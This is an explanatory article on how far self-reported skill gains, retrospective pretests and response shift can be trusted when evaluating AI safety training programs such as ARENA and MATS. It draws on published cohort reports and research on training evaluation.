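# How reliable are self-reported gains in evaluating AI safety training programs?

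## What is a self-reported gain?

A self-reported gain is the difference between how skilled a person says they are after a program and how skilled they say they were before it. Programs that train people for AI safety work often rely on these gains as evidence of learning. At ARENA, a five-week course in London, the 26 people who finished in June 2026 rated their skill in reinforcement learning (a way of training software through trial and reward) at an average of 3.0 out of 10 before the course and 6.0 after it, an average self-reported gain of 3 points.

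It is less clear what the 3 points measure. On ARENA's scale, 1 is a complete beginner and 10 is a complete expert, so participants have to decide for themselves what a 3 or a 6 means. A participant who goes from 3 to 6 may now be able to write a program they couldn't write five weeks earlier, or they may have much the same ability and more confidence. Their idea of an expert may also have changed during the course, in which case the two ratings aren't on the same scale. Even if their ability did improve, a motivated person with five free weeks might have learned as much from a textbook.

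AI safety training programs prepare people to work on preventing harm from advanced AI. Taught courses such as ARENA's follow a curriculum of lectures and coding exercises. In research fellowships, participants work on a project under a mentor, often for pay. MATS, a nonprofit, offers its autumn 2026 fellows $5,000 a month for living expenses and $8,000 a month for computing. Part-time groups, many of them at universities, schedule their meetings around members' studies or jobs.

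Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, estimates that these programs have received at least $70 million. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that supports both ARENA and MATS, gave over $150 million in 2025 through its capacity-building team, according to a member of that team in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, though that sum also covers career advice, conferences and other ways to bring people into the field. Coefficient Giving has to decide which programs to renew, and the team surveyed a few hundred people in 2020 and again in 2023, partly to judge its own past grants. ARENA's organizers count improvement in machine learning skills among their four criteria of success, and they use participants' responses to decide what to change in the next cohort's lectures and exercises.

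### Three ratings and two gains

A program can ask for three self-ratings. The pretest is the rating that a participant gives at the start. The posttest is their answer to the same question at the end. The retrospective pretest also comes at the end but concerns the beginning: looking back, how skilled were you on the first day? Health researchers call this last rating the then-test. (In ordinary speech a pretest is an exam. Here "pretest" and "posttest" mean self-ratings, unless the word "objective" stands in front of them.)

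Two different gains come out of these ratings:

- posttest minus pretest
- posttest minus retrospective pretest

The participant who moved from 3 to 6 has a gain of 3 points by the usual subtraction. If they decide on the last day that they had really started at 2, their gain on the retrospective measure is 4 points.

Real groups show the same divergence. *Measures of Program Effectiveness Based on Retrospective Pretest Data* (Nimon, Zigarmi and Allen, 2011) reports all three ratings from 38 managers on a leadership course that lasted about four days. The managers rated how well they made goals clear to their staff, on a scale from 1 to 7. Their average was 5.40 at the start and 5.90 at the end. When they were then asked to rate themselves as they had been at the start, their average was 5.21. The gain was 0.50 with the pretest as the baseline and 0.69 with the retrospective pretest, more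 than a third larger. Since both gains use the same posttest, the whole difference of 0.19 comes from the managers having revised their opinion of how they were at the start.

Evaluators have long disagreed about which of the two baselines is more accurate. People may judge their earlier skill better once a course has taught them what the skill involves. Or they may assume the course helped, and so remember themselves as less skilled than they were.

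Evaluators often choose a retrospective pretest for convenience, since it needs only one form. *Using the Retrospective Post-then-Pre Questionnaire Design*, a guide for community educators from the UW–Madison Division of Extension, notes that the before and after answers are on the same sheet, so the evaluator can pair them without knowing who wrote them. Allen and Nimon (2007), in *Retrospective Pretest*, add that the method still works when people arrive late or leave early. They also caution that it does not replace the ordinary pretest and posttest, and recommend it when time or money rules out an independent assessment of learning. ARENA instead surveys its participants twice, before the first day and on the last day.

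Both kinds of gain differ from a direct question such as "how much did you learn?", which yields a single number without a starting or finishing level. ARENA also asks some direct questions, such as whether participants feel that they achieved their goals. An 8 out of 10 on that question could come from someone who went from beginner to competent, someone who was already good and got slightly better, or someone whose goals were modest. It also can't be compared with a gain of 3 points, because the two are in different units. The retrospective pretest does resemble a direct question in one respect, since people who fill in "before" and "after" in one sitting can see the change they are reporting. The University of New Mexico (UNM), in workshop material on writing surveys, accordingly describes what the method collects as perceived change and warns that it is not a true assessment of skill.

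### Feeling more able, being more able, and why

People use a self-reported gain to support three separate claims: that participants feel more able, that they are more able, and that the program caused the improvement. If a participant answered honestly, a rise in their self-rating from 3 to 6 is good evidence that they feel more able, but the other two claims need further evidence.

To show that participants are more able, an evaluator needs a valid measure, meaning one whose scores rise and fall with the skill. The obvious candidate is an objective test, such as asking each participant to write a program that learns to play a simple game and using a script to check whether it does. Self-ratings might be valid too, but the only way to find out is to compare them with test results. Sitzmann, Ely and colleagues (2010), in *Self-Assessment of Knowledge*, pooled studies from education and workplace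 training that allowed this comparison. Self-assessed knowledge was moderately related to measured learning, and more strongly related to motivation. Yet nearly a third of the evaluation studies they examined presented self-assessed knowledge as evidence of learning. None of this research concerned AI safety programs, but ARENA has a similar reservation about its own surveys. In its report on the preceding cohort, it called self-assessment "an imperfect mechanism to measure skill improvement".

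Even a close match between ratings and test scores would not establish the size of the gain. If every participant added one point to their rating on the last day out of enthusiasm, the ratings would still rank them correctly from weakest to strongest, but the average gain would be one point too high.

Showing that the program caused the improvement requires a valid measure and a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened to the same people without the program. Suppose that similar applicants who did not get a place went from 3 to 5 over the same five weeks by studying alone. The program would then account for 1 of the 3 points, even if every rating were exact. Replacing the ratings with an exam would not change this. *What pre and post tests cannot tell you* argues that testing one group before and after, the most common way to evaluate training in global health and humanitarian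 work, cannot establish that the training produced the change in scores.

AI safety programs are in much the same position. Thomas-Walters looked at 17 of them and found that none had published results for any comparison group. Those that discuss a counterfactual ask participants to estimate it. ARENA, for example, asks how many weeks it would have taken them to learn the same material on their own. This is a sensible question, but the answer is also a self-report, and it concerns something that never happened.

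### Where self-ratings fit among Kirkpatrick's four levels

Training professionals have a standard scheme for sorting this kind of evidence, which Donald Kirkpatrick introduced in the 1950s. It divides evaluation into four levels: reaction, learning, behavior and results. The definitions in the table follow *The Kirkpatrick Model*, the current description from Kirkpatrick Partners, the company that carries on his work. The examples apply them to a course in reinforcement learning.

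| Level | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reaction | Whether participants find the program engaging, relevant and to their liking | A rating of how much they enjoyed the week |
| 2. Learning | Whether they acquire the intended knowledge, skills, attitude, confidence and commitment | A coding test |
| 3. Behavior | Whether they do the things that matter once they are back in their own setting | A former participant uses the methods in a safety research job |
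| 4. Results | Whether the organization achieves what it set out to achieve | Research that makes AI systems safer |

Evaluators measure the outcomes at the top of this table far more often than those at the bottom. *Effectiveness of Training in Organizations* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 2003) cites a 2002 industry survey in which 78 percent of organizations measured reactions, 32 percent learning, 9 percent behavior and 7 percent results.

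It is not obvious whether a self-rating of skill belongs under learning or reactions in the scheme. Allen and Nimon count it as learning. In the research that Arthur and colleagues reviewed, however, evaluators typically measured learning with written or practical tests and used self-report for reactions. Arthur and colleagues saw very little reason to think that liking a course shows how much someone learned from it. Sitzmann and colleagues found that self-ratings correlate with motivation and satisfaction, which also suggests that they behave partly like reactions.

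Within the learning level, *An Introduction to The New World Kirkpatrick® Model* (Kirkpatrick and Kirkpatrick, 2022) separates skill ("I can do it right now") from confidence ("I think I can do it on the job"). People asked about their skill may well answer about their confidence instead. The two are easy to confuse, and ARENA itself describes its topic ratings as "self-reported competence" in one place and "domain confidence" in another. It is safest to treat a self-rating as evidence of confidence, and as evidence of skill only as far as tests confirm it. Self-ratings are still useful, because confidence can affect whether people apply what they learned. Kirkpatrick and Kirkpatrick added it to the learning level because employers keep retraining people who already have the skill but, for other reasons, don't use it at work.

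### Effect size

Programs use different scales, so a gain of 3 points on a 10-point scale is hard to compare with half a point on a 7-point scale. Researchers therefore convert gains into effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between two means divided by a standard deviation, which measures how spread out individual scores are around their average. If a cohort's mean rating rises from 3 to 6 and the standard deviation is 2, the effect size is 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5. With a standard deviation of 3, the same rise gives an effect size of 1.

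Allen and Nimon studied a three-day conference for secondary school educators. After each of 75 one-hour sessions, they handed out a form on which people rated their knowledge of the subject before and after the session, on a scale from 1 to 5. In one session with 102 responses, the average rating was 3.24 for before and 3.92 for after, a gain of 0.68. The standard deviations were 1.01 and 0.83, or about 0.92 combined. Dividing the gain by the combined standard deviation gives an effect size of 0.74.

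The spread of the ratings can influence the effect size as much as the gain does. In another session, the average rose by 1.02 points, for an effect size of 0.94. In a third, it rose by 0.75 points, but the effect size was larger, at 1.29, because participants' ratings were much closer together. A program that admits people with very similar backgrounds could therefore report a larger effect size than a mixed program, even if its participants learned no more.

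Across all 75 conference sessions, the average effect size was 1.27. For workplace training in general, Arthur and colleagues found an average of 0.63 on measures of learning, from 234 results covering about 15,000 people. An hour at a conference is very unlikely to have taught twice as much as the usual workplace course. The conference figure comes from people rating their own knowledge twice on one form, with no comparison group. The workplace figure comes largely from tests, and Arthur and colleagues excluded studies that only measured a single group before and after training.

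## What do AI safety programs report about learning?

ARENA publishes a report after each cohort, and its evidence of learning comes from surveys at the start and end of the course. All 26 people who finished ARENA 8.0, in May and June 2026, answered both. The two surveys cover the same topics so that ARENA could compare the averages. ARENA labels only the ends of the skill scale, as "beginner" and "expert".

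Some questions cover a whole field. Besides reinforcement learning, ARENA teaches interpretability (studying an AI model's internal computations to work out how it reaches its answers) and evaluations (tests of what a language model can do or tends to do). Participants also rate how confident they are that they could complete specific tasks, such as building a DQN agent (a program that uses a neural network to learn which actions earn the most reward) or a PPO agent (which learns by a different method). The table compares ARENA 8.0 with ARENA 7.0, which had 29 participants and ran in January and February 2026.

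| Average self-rating | 7.0: before → after | Gain | 8.0: before → after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 3.7 → 7.0 | 3.3 | 3.7 → 6.4 | 2.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.0 → 7.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 → 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Evaluations | 4.5 → 7.9 | 3.4 | 3.7 → 7.3 | 3.6 |
| Building a DQN agent | 6.1 → 9.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 → 7.9 | 4.6 |
| Building a PPO agent | 5.5 → 9.0 | 3.5 | 2.9 → 7.6 | 4.7 |
| Designing an evaluation | 6.4 → 9.3 | 2.9 | 5.0 → 8.1 | 3.1 |

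(ARENA gives the final interpretability rating for 8.0 as 6.4 in its summary and 6.3 further down.)

Both cohorts finished with higher ratings on the tasks than on the fields. ARENA 8.0 participants rated themselves 6.0 in reinforcement learning but 7.9 for building a DQN agent. Both answers can be honest, since an expert in the field knows far more than how to build one well-known kind of agent. But the reported gain from the same week of teaching was 3.0 or 4.6 points, depending on the question. ARENA describes its reinforcement learning results as the largest gains of the cohort, which is true of the tasks, but among the three fields, ratings for evaluations rose the most. The task questions are more useful because someone could check whether a participant can build an agent that runs and learns.

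It is hard to say which ARENA cohort learned more about DQN agents. The 8.0 cohort gained 4.6 points and the 7.0 cohort gained 3.2, but the 7.0 cohort started at 6.1 out of 10, so it could gain at most 3.9. It gained 82 percent of the points available to it, while the 8.0 cohort gained 69 percent of its available 6.7. Participants who reach the top of the scale can't report further improvement. After ARENA 8.0, 16 of the 26 gave themselves 10 out of 10 for building a small transformer (the kind of neural network behind most language models) from scratch.

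The two cohorts also started almost three points apart on that question, and ARENA explains high and low ratings differently. It took the 7.0 cohort's higher ratings in reinforcement learning and evaluations as consistent with its impression that the group was unusually strong. The 8.0 cohort rated itself lower at the start, but ARENA did not conclude that this group was weaker, since it had come through the most competitive application round so far. ARENA thought that the cohort's many doctoral researchers from outside AI safety were especially conscious of how much they had to learn. Both explanations are plausible, but if a high rating can reflect skill and a low one modesty, the ratings are weak evidence of either. And if newcomers underrated themselves out of modesty in May but no longer did by late June, part of the 4.6-point gain reflects that change rather than learning.

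Enjoying a course may also raise participants' self-ratings. ARENA has asked similar questions since at least spring 2025, when the ARENA 5.0 cohort's self-ratings in reinforcement learning rose from 3.2 to 6.4. Of the four cohorts from 5.0 onward, 7.0 and 5.0 enjoyed the course most (9.7 and 9.3 out of 10, against 8.9 and 8.8 for the others). They also finished with the highest self-ratings in both reinforcement learning and evaluations. Better teaching or a good mood on the last day could explain this pattern, and four cohorts are too few to tell.

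ARENA calls its participants "significantly more confident" but reports no significance test. It notes that self-rated skills vary widely within a cohort but gives no standard deviations, so nobody outside ARENA can calculate an effect size.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gains. If individual gains had a standard deviation of 2 points, the average gain of 26 people would have a margin of error of about 0.8 points, far less than the gain of 4.6. Comparisons between cohorts are less certain. Under the same assumption, the difference between two cohorts' gains has a margin of error of about 1.1 points, so the interpretability gains of 3.3 and 2.7 don't show that ARENA taught the subject better in January than in June.

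ARENA gives applicants a coding test but reports no test at the end of the course and no later check on what participants retained. In the interpretability week of ARENA 8.0, some participants said that they and others had got only about halfway through the material. Yet the cohort's average confidence in identifying circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular function, rose from 4.3 to 7.9. A count of completed exercises would help to explain this increase.

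Participants finished with a higher rating in evaluations than in the other two fields, which is also puzzling because they often complained that the evaluations exercises gave less immediate feedback on whether their work was on track. Some wanted clearer guidance on what distinguishes a strong evaluation from a weak one. Without that guidance, people will struggle to judge how good they are at designing evaluations. A badly designed evaluation can still run and produce a score, whereas a badly built DQN agent usually fails to learn, so the person building it notices.

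Six of the 29 participants in ARENA 7.0 skipped the optional first week on neural networks, but ARENA included their ratings in that week's averages, which rose from 6.2 to 8.7. If ARENA had reported the six separately, readers could have seen how much ratings rise without that week's teaching, though only roughly, because the six used neural networks for the rest of the course.

### ARENA's question about the first survey

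After ARENA 6.0, in autumn 2025, some participants told the organizers that their ratings might understate what they had learned, because during the course they had discovered gaps in their knowledge that they were unaware of when they answered the first survey. ARENA published this concern next to its results and called it a difficult issue to solve robustly.

To account for the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that people with little skill at something tend to overrate themselves at it, ARENA added a question to the following cohort's final survey. It asked participants "in hindsight, how accurately do you think you assessed your own knowledge" five weeks ago. The 7.0 participants split about evenly between saying they had overestimated themselves, underestimated themselves and been accurate. In the 8.0 cohort, most said they had been broadly accurate, a "significant minority" said they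 had underestimated themselves, and two said they had overestimated themselves.

These answers have different consequences for the gain. The table shows three imaginary participants who all finish at 7.

| Hindsight answer | First rating | What they now think was right | Reported gain | Gain by hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Underestimated | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Overestimated | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

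Underestimating yourself at the start inflates the reported gain, and overestimating yourself shrinks it. The participants who commented in 2025 worried about overestimation, but in the 8.0 cohort only two people said they had overestimated themselves, and more said they had underestimated themselves. Taken at face value, the hindsight answers suggest that ARENA 8.0's published gains are somewhat too large. For 7.0, the errors may roughly cancel out if people overestimated themselves by about as much as others underestimated themselves.

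By a rough calculation, most of the DQN gain would remain after correcting for people who misjudged themselves in their first rating. Suppose that the "significant minority" was 8 of the 26 people, that these 8 rated themselves 1.5 points too low, and that 2 others rated themselves 1.5 points too high. The average first rating would then be too low by (8 × 1.5 − 2 × 1.5) ÷ 26, or about 0.35 points, and the gain would fall from 4.6 to about 4.3. If each person was off by 3 points instead, the correction would be about 0.7 points.

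All of those inputs are guesses except the two overestimators and the total of 26, and the question doesn't provide data to replace the guesses. Participants answered whether they had been wrong, but not by how many points. They also answered about their knowledge in general, though someone may have overrated their programming and underrated their grasp of interpretability. ARENA doesn't report the answers alongside the same people's ratings, so readers can't tell whether those who underestimated themselves also had the largest gains.

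A hindsight answer is also a self-assessment. Participants give it on the last day, when they may not remember what they wrote five weeks earlier. It also concerns only the first rating, so someone who overrates themselves at the end will still report too large a gain, even if their first rating was accurate. A retrospective pretest for each skill would at least provide a starting score to subtract from the final one, though it also depends on memory.

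The question is still worth asking because the answers can indicate which way ARENA's baseline might be wrong. ARENA published the 7.0 answers even though it reported no clear trend.

### Self-ratings and mentor ratings at MATS

Few programs are this open about their methods. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters found that only two of the 17 programs published methodological caveats next to their headline figures. None had specified its outcome measures before a cohort began. Thomas-Walters also noted that programs with full reports, such as ARENA and MATS, gave more modest figures than those whose numbers appeared only in recruitment posts or donation appeals. A commenter from MATS replied that Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed investigations of MATS's impact but never published them.

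The table compares ARENA with MATS and TARA, a part-time course in Sydney and Melbourne. MATS has two rows because the measures it publishes have changed.

| Program | Rated by participants | Rated by others | Tested | Tracked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 8.0 (2026) | Skills before and after | None reported | Coding, at admission | Job plans on the last day |
| MATS, winter 2023–24 | Skills before and after | Mentor ratings, graded plans and talks | Coding, for some applicants | Grants for further research |
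| MATS, 2026 analyses | What alumni think helped them | Mentor ratings, graded plans | Coding, for applicants in several cohorts | Jobs, funding and publications |
| TARA (2025) | Weekly confidence, change in motivation | None reported | None reported | Early career moves |

The 2023–24 figures are now mainly of historical interest. That winter, 63 people took part in MATS, most of them spending ten weeks on research in Berkeley. MATS reported that their self-ratings out of 10 rose by an average of 1.53 points for depth of technical skill, 1.93 for breadth of knowledge, 1.35 for research taste (judgment about which directions to pursue), and 1.25 for theory of change (an account of how their work would make AI safer).

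Most of ARENA's gains are about twice as large as MATS's, but the two programs used different scales. On MATS's scale for depth, 5 was an average researcher in the domain and 10 was world class. On its scale for research taste, 8 was someone who could typically find and pursue fruitful directions independently, and 10 was someone who could lead a research team. Descriptions like these leave participants less room to decide for themselves what each number means. It is also harder to move up three points when the top of the scale is world class.

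Some participants' ratings fell, and MATS suggested that they might have used the scale inconsistently or realized that they had understood less at the start than they had thought. It had offered the same two explanations the previous summer, when self-rated understanding of the main research agendas in AI safety rose by 1.75 points on average but two people's ratings dropped by one point. MATS noted that participants in that program could not see their earlier answers. One participant replied that the two might actually have understood less by the end, since MATS had led the participant to concentrate on a few areas and read less widely. Small changes in self-ratings are equally ambiguous whether they are increases or decreases.

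Halfway through the 2023–24 program, MATS mentors also rated participants on the same four dimensions, with averages between 6.9 and 7.4. MATS compared each mentor's rating with the midpoint between the participant's first and last self-ratings. The two often differed on depth and breadth, and mentors tended to give the higher rating. This is some evidence that participants weren't simply overstating their skills. But each mentor rated only once, so the comparison can't show how much participants improved. Mentors had also generally chosen their own participants, which may have inclined them to give higher ratings.

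Participants' self-ratings on one skill, submitting a grant proposal, can be partly checked against a funder's decisions. At the start, 69 percent felt unconfident or very unconfident about it, and by the end, 82 percent felt confident or very confident. Forty-two participants applied to the Long-Term Future Fund to continue their projects and 30 got funding, so their confidence evidently had some basis. But nobody knows how many would have won grants ten weeks earlier, and the fund was choosing promising projects and people rather than grading their writing.

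More recently, MATS has relied on other evidence. An unsigned analysis of fellow selection at MATS (2026) draws on application data, mentor evaluations, graded research plans, publications and an alumni survey, but does not list self-ratings from before and after the program among its sources. Mentors now rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment, according to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* They barely distinguish between the four, and a single underlying factor accounts for 60 to 70 percent of the variation in their ratings. The selection analysis attributes this to a halo effect, in which mentors who are impressed by a fellow rate them highly on everything. Mentor ratings may therefore be a poor guide to what fellows learned, even if they are a fair guide to who is impressive.

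Mentor ratings can't show whether the teaching has improved, because a program that admits more skilled people can expect higher ratings even if it teaches no better than before. At MATS, average mentor ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, 6.0 to 9.0. Earlier, a commenter from MATS wrote in *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* that mentor ratings, job placements and scores on CodeSignal, a commercial programming test, had consistently increased. Both could be true if the increase in mentor ratings came before cohort 6.0.

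MATS's experience with CodeSignal shows the risk of replacing self-ratings with whatever test is convenient. In three cohorts, applicants' scores predicted admission but had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings. This may be partly because selection removed most low scorers, leaving little variation in scores among those admitted. A general programming test may also miss much of what makes someone good at research.

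Graded work has a similar problem. Fellows write a research plan during the program, and reviewers score it. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares these scores with mentor ratings using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores put everyone in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.23 in cohort 7.0, 0.11 in 8.0 and 0.06 in 9.0, with between 72 and 98 fellows in each comparison. The scores were almost unrelated to later publications, with correlations between −0.04 and 0.08.

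The MATS analysis suggests that reviewers and mentors may value different things, but the scores may also be mostly noise. The analysis recommends keeping the plans as a useful exercise but not treating the grades as a substitute for mentors' judgments. An outside rating avoids the participant's own bias, but someone still has to show that it measures the skill in question. In *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, MATS acknowledges that it can't observe quality directly and has only proxies, which it measured differently in different cohorts.

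### Careers and projects

Many programs emphasize careers over skills. The commenter from MATS described its main goal as getting talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible. Employment is a sensible measure of that goal, but a much weaker measure of learning. Six participants in ARENA 8.0 had secured full-time AI safety jobs by the last day, but ARENA points out that all six had their offers before the course began.

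Even a job that someone finds because of a program may not reflect new skills. In the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked its alumni what the program had done for them and received 123 responses. Alumni mentioned increased research or technical skill most often, 32 times. They mentioned a stronger résumé 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. The accompanying commentary says that alumni named skill less often than connections and credentials, which is true only if the last three counts are added together. The analysis treats the survey as an upper bound on MATS's impact, since engaged and successful alumni are the most likely to respond.

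BlueDot Impact, which runs courses of 25 to 40 hours, advertises that 25 percent of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" of completing a course. Thomas-Walters objected that BlueDot doesn't define an impactful role, say how many graduates the percentage is based on or describe its method. Even with those details, the figure wouldn't show how much graduates had learned.

ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, published an impact assessment in response to Thomas-Walters's article. Its representative wrote that it had chosen its outcome measures before surveying alumni, and that it reports caveats and the full cost per outcome. It had no comparison group but aimed to add one for its next cohort. SPAR, a part-time program that pairs participants with research mentors, was among the 17 programs in the audit and had not published results from a comparison group either.

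TARA taught part of ARENA's curriculum on Saturdays over 14 weeks in 2025, and 19 of its 21 participants finished. Its question about learning was more direct. Every week, it asked participants how confident they were that they could explain the previous week's key concepts to a new participant. Most were moderately to very confident. They had the most difficulty with week 8, which covered OthelloGPT, a small model trained on the board game Othello.

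This question has advantages over a rating from beginner to expert. It describes a task participants can imagine doing, is asked while the material is fresh, and shows the organizers which week needs work. But TARA reports no skill ratings from before the course, so its results show how confident participants were, not how much they gained. A participant who already understood neural networks in February would look the same as one who learned about them in March.

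TARA did ask about change in motivation, by having participants compare themselves at the end of the program with how they were before it. Fifteen of the 19 said they were more motivated to pursue a career in AI safety. One was less motivated, mainly because the curriculum was so difficult.

TARA also required every participant to complete and present a project. Projects included building evaluations, testing ways to steer a model's behavior and studying how language models plan ahead. An independent marker could have scored this work for evidence of the skills TARA teaches, but TARA describes the projects without reporting any scores.

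## Can a real gain disappear because standards rise?

A participant can learn a lot on a course and still rate themselves the same on the last day as on the first. For example, someone might join a course on evaluations after a year of using language models at work. They think designing an evaluation means writing some questions and counting the correct answers, so they rate themselves 5 out of 10. During the course, they learn that a model may have seen the questions in training, that small changes in wording can change its answers, and that a score means little without another score to compare it with. By the last day, they can deal with some of these problems, but they rate themselves 5 again and think they should have put 2 at the start.

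Both 5s are honest, but they reflect different standards. Evaluators call this change a response shift. Allen and Nimon explain that people who don't know enough about a skill to judge their own level usually overestimate it. If a course then teaches them what the skill involves, it raises both their skill and the standard they judge it by.

The size of the shift is the pretest minus the retrospective pretest, which in this example is 5 − 2 = 3. The two kinds of gain are therefore related by simple arithmetic:

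ordinary gain = retrospective gain − shift

The table shows four imaginary participants who remember their earlier skill accurately. Each went from 2 to 5 by the standard they hold at the end.

| Pretest | Posttest | Retrospective pretest | Shift | Ordinary gain | Retrospective gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | 2 | 4 | −1 | 3 |

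Their average ordinary gain is 0.75 points, a quarter of what they learned, and one of them seems to have got worse.

A comparison group does not solve this problem. Howard (1980), in *Response-Shift Bias*, warned that even a randomized experiment can give a wrong answer if the training changes how people judge themselves. Suppose that untrained people rate themselves 5 both times because neither their skill nor their standard has changed. The trained people have learned something but now judge themselves by a higher standard, so they also rate themselves 5 both times, and the training appears to have had no effect. On an objective test, the two groups would differ because the answer key stays the same.

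### Howard's workshops

The psychologist George Howard and his colleagues encountered response shift while evaluating a communication workshop for the Air Force. The workshop was meant to make people less dogmatic, but participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterward. They told Howard's team in interviews that the workshop had changed their view of how dogmatic they had been beforehand. The team published this result in 1979 with four further studies, which *A Review of the Retrospective Pretest* (Nimon and Allen, 2007) summarizes.

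The team repeated the workshop with two groups. One group rated themselves before and after, and on average reported no change. The other group gave both ratings at the end, and 71 percent of them reported becoming less dogmatic. The two groups' posttests did not differ significantly, so the results differed because the groups rated their starting points differently. The second group's ratings also matched what participants wrote about the workshop, but those comments were self-reports too, and nobody had yet checked whether participants actually became less dogmatic.

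Howard's team therefore turned to skills that other people could observe. They recruited women who scored as "highly feminine" on a questionnaire about sex roles and randomly assigned them to a control group or to training in skills stereotyped as masculine, such as assertiveness. Before and after the training, the women rated themselves on several scales and responded aloud to eight taped situations, and the researchers coded what they said. The trained women shifted their baseline and the control group did not, as one would expect if the training caused the shift. Of 12 comparisons between the groups, 4 were statistically significant with ordinary gains and 8 with retrospective gains. The retrospective gains also correlated more strongly with the changes in the women's recorded responses.

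The last of the five studies followed students through a semester-long course in helping skills. Each student interviewed a volunteer client for half an hour before the course and again after it, and judges rated the interviews. The judges' ratings and the retrospective gains both showed a significant improvement, but the ordinary gains showed no overall effect. This is good evidence that a real gain can fail to show up in self-ratings taken before and after a course.

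Howard's team also checked whether the students had forgotten their first ratings. After the students had filled in the posttest and retrospective pretest, the team asked them to recall their original ratings. Their answers were almost identical to their real pretests and significantly different from their retrospective ones. Many students also volunteered reasons why their first ratings had been wrong.

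Nimon and Allen report that Howard recommended adding the retrospective pretest to the usual pretest and posttest ratings, at least until someone found a better remedy. Evaluators could then see both baselines. Some later evaluators went further and dropped the ordinary pretest.

### Why Howard's team distrusted their own correlations

Howard's team cautioned against relying on correlations between self-reported and objective gains, because gains are often unreliable. A gain contains the random error of two measurements. Subtracting one measurement from the other also removes much of the real, stable difference between participants, such as one being better than another throughout.

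A standard formula shows how serious this can be. The reliability of a rating is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between people. If the pretest and posttest are equally reliable and equally spread out, then:

reliability of the gain = (reliability of each rating − correlation between them) ÷ (1 − correlation between them)

If two ratings each have a reliability of 0.8 and correlate at 0.6, the gain between them has a reliability of only (0.8 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 0.5. If the gain on the objective test is equally unreliable, a true correlation of 0.6 between the two gains will be measured as about 0.3. Nimon and Allen add that the formula's simplifying assumptions make gains look as unreliable as possible, so gains are not always this unreliable. But when measurement error weakens two correlations this much, a small difference between them is weak evidence of a real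 difference.

A correlation also can't show which average gain is right, since it stays the same if everyone's standard rises by the same amount. The helping-skills study partly avoids this problem because the judges' and students' ratings each gave an average change. It supports the claim that students improved, but judges and students used different scales, so it can't show that the retrospective gain was the right size.

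### Leadership courses and home visits

Some of the largest shifts come from leadership training. *Response Shift Bias* (Rohs, 1999) compared two classes taking the same ten-week undergraduate course in agricultural leadership with the same instructor. Students rated themselves on 30 items, for a total between 0 and 90. The class that gave its ratings on the first and last days went from 70.00 to 70.36, which would suggest that the course had achieved nothing. The class that gave both the before and after ratings on the last day went from 52.04 to 68.40. A third class, which did not take the course, went from 64.56 to 63.97.

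Rohs attributed the 18-point difference between the two starting ratings to response shift, arguing that group exercises had shown students they were worse at delegating and listening than they had believed. This is plausible, but the two baselines came from different people, and Rohs used no objective test. The explanation also fits one of the 30 items, good manners, badly. The class that looked back rated their earlier manners at 1.72 out of 3, while the other class had rated theirs at 2.20 at the start of the course. A course on leadership theory and conflict management is unlikely to have given students a stricter standard of good manners. Either the two classes differed from the start or something besides the course content lowered the retrospective ratings.

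In *Changing estimates of leadership ability before a programme*, Lyons, Kingsley-Smith and colleagues collected all three ratings from the same 17 health professionals on an eight-month course at a British hospital. On one questionnaire, participants improved significantly on 11 of 12 items compared with the retrospective pretest, and on 4 of 12 compared with the ordinary pretest. On another, they improved significantly in all seven areas compared with the retrospective pretest, and in three compared with the ordinary one. Lyons and colleagues thought the retrospective results fitted better with what else they knew about the course, such as the improvement projects that participants started. They acknowledged that they could not rule out inflated retrospective gains without an objective measure for each item.

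Counts of significant results, such as these and Howard's 8 out of 12, can mislead. A statistical test detects a change more easily if people change by similar amounts, and two ratings on the same form tend to be correlated. If all 17 people, without much thought, rated their earlier self one point below their present self, the result would be highly significant.

Pratt, McGuigan and Katzev (2000), in *Measuring program outcomes*, found a response shift in a much larger group and outside the classroom. They followed 307 mothers with firstborn babies in a home-visiting program that aimed to prevent child abuse. Where a shift was present, comparing the ordinary pretest and posttest underestimated the program's effects, and they judged the retrospective pretest to be the more legitimate baseline. These mothers resemble newcomers to a technical field, since it is hard to know how good you are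 at looking after a baby before you have had one. But caring for a baby could raise a mother's standards even without the home visits. The study also used a self-report measure, so it is better evidence that the two baselines differed than that either one was right.

### Students who shifted without being taught

The most informative study after Howard's had both an objective test and an untaught group. Nakonezny and Rodgers (2005), in *An Empirical Evaluation Of The Retrospective Pretest*, studied 240 undergraduates in Texas. Of these, 124 were taking a course that included lectures on the epidemiology of infectious diseases, and 116 were taking a health course that did not. All of them rated their knowledge of the subject from 0 ("not much at all") to 5 ("very very much"), with a verbal label at every point, and answered ten multiple-choice questions.

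The taught students clearly learned something. Among those who took every test, the average score rose from 1.82 to 4.06, while the average for comparable untaught students fell from 1.67 to 1.50. The table shows self-ratings averaged over the two subgroups that completed an ordinary pretest.

| Average self-rating | Taught | Untaught |
|---|---|---|
| Pretest | 1.05 | 0.93 |
| Retrospective pretest | 0.89 | 0.63 |
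| Posttest | 2.28 | 1.03 |
| Ordinary gain | 1.23 | 0.10 |
| Retrospective gain | 1.39 | 0.40 |

The taught students lowered their baseline ratings by 0.16 points (effect size 0.20), a change that was not significant at the usual threshold. Measuring from the ordinary pretest therefore understated their learning only slightly. The untaught students lowered theirs by 0.30 points (effect size 0.39), although they had attended no lectures that could have changed their standard.

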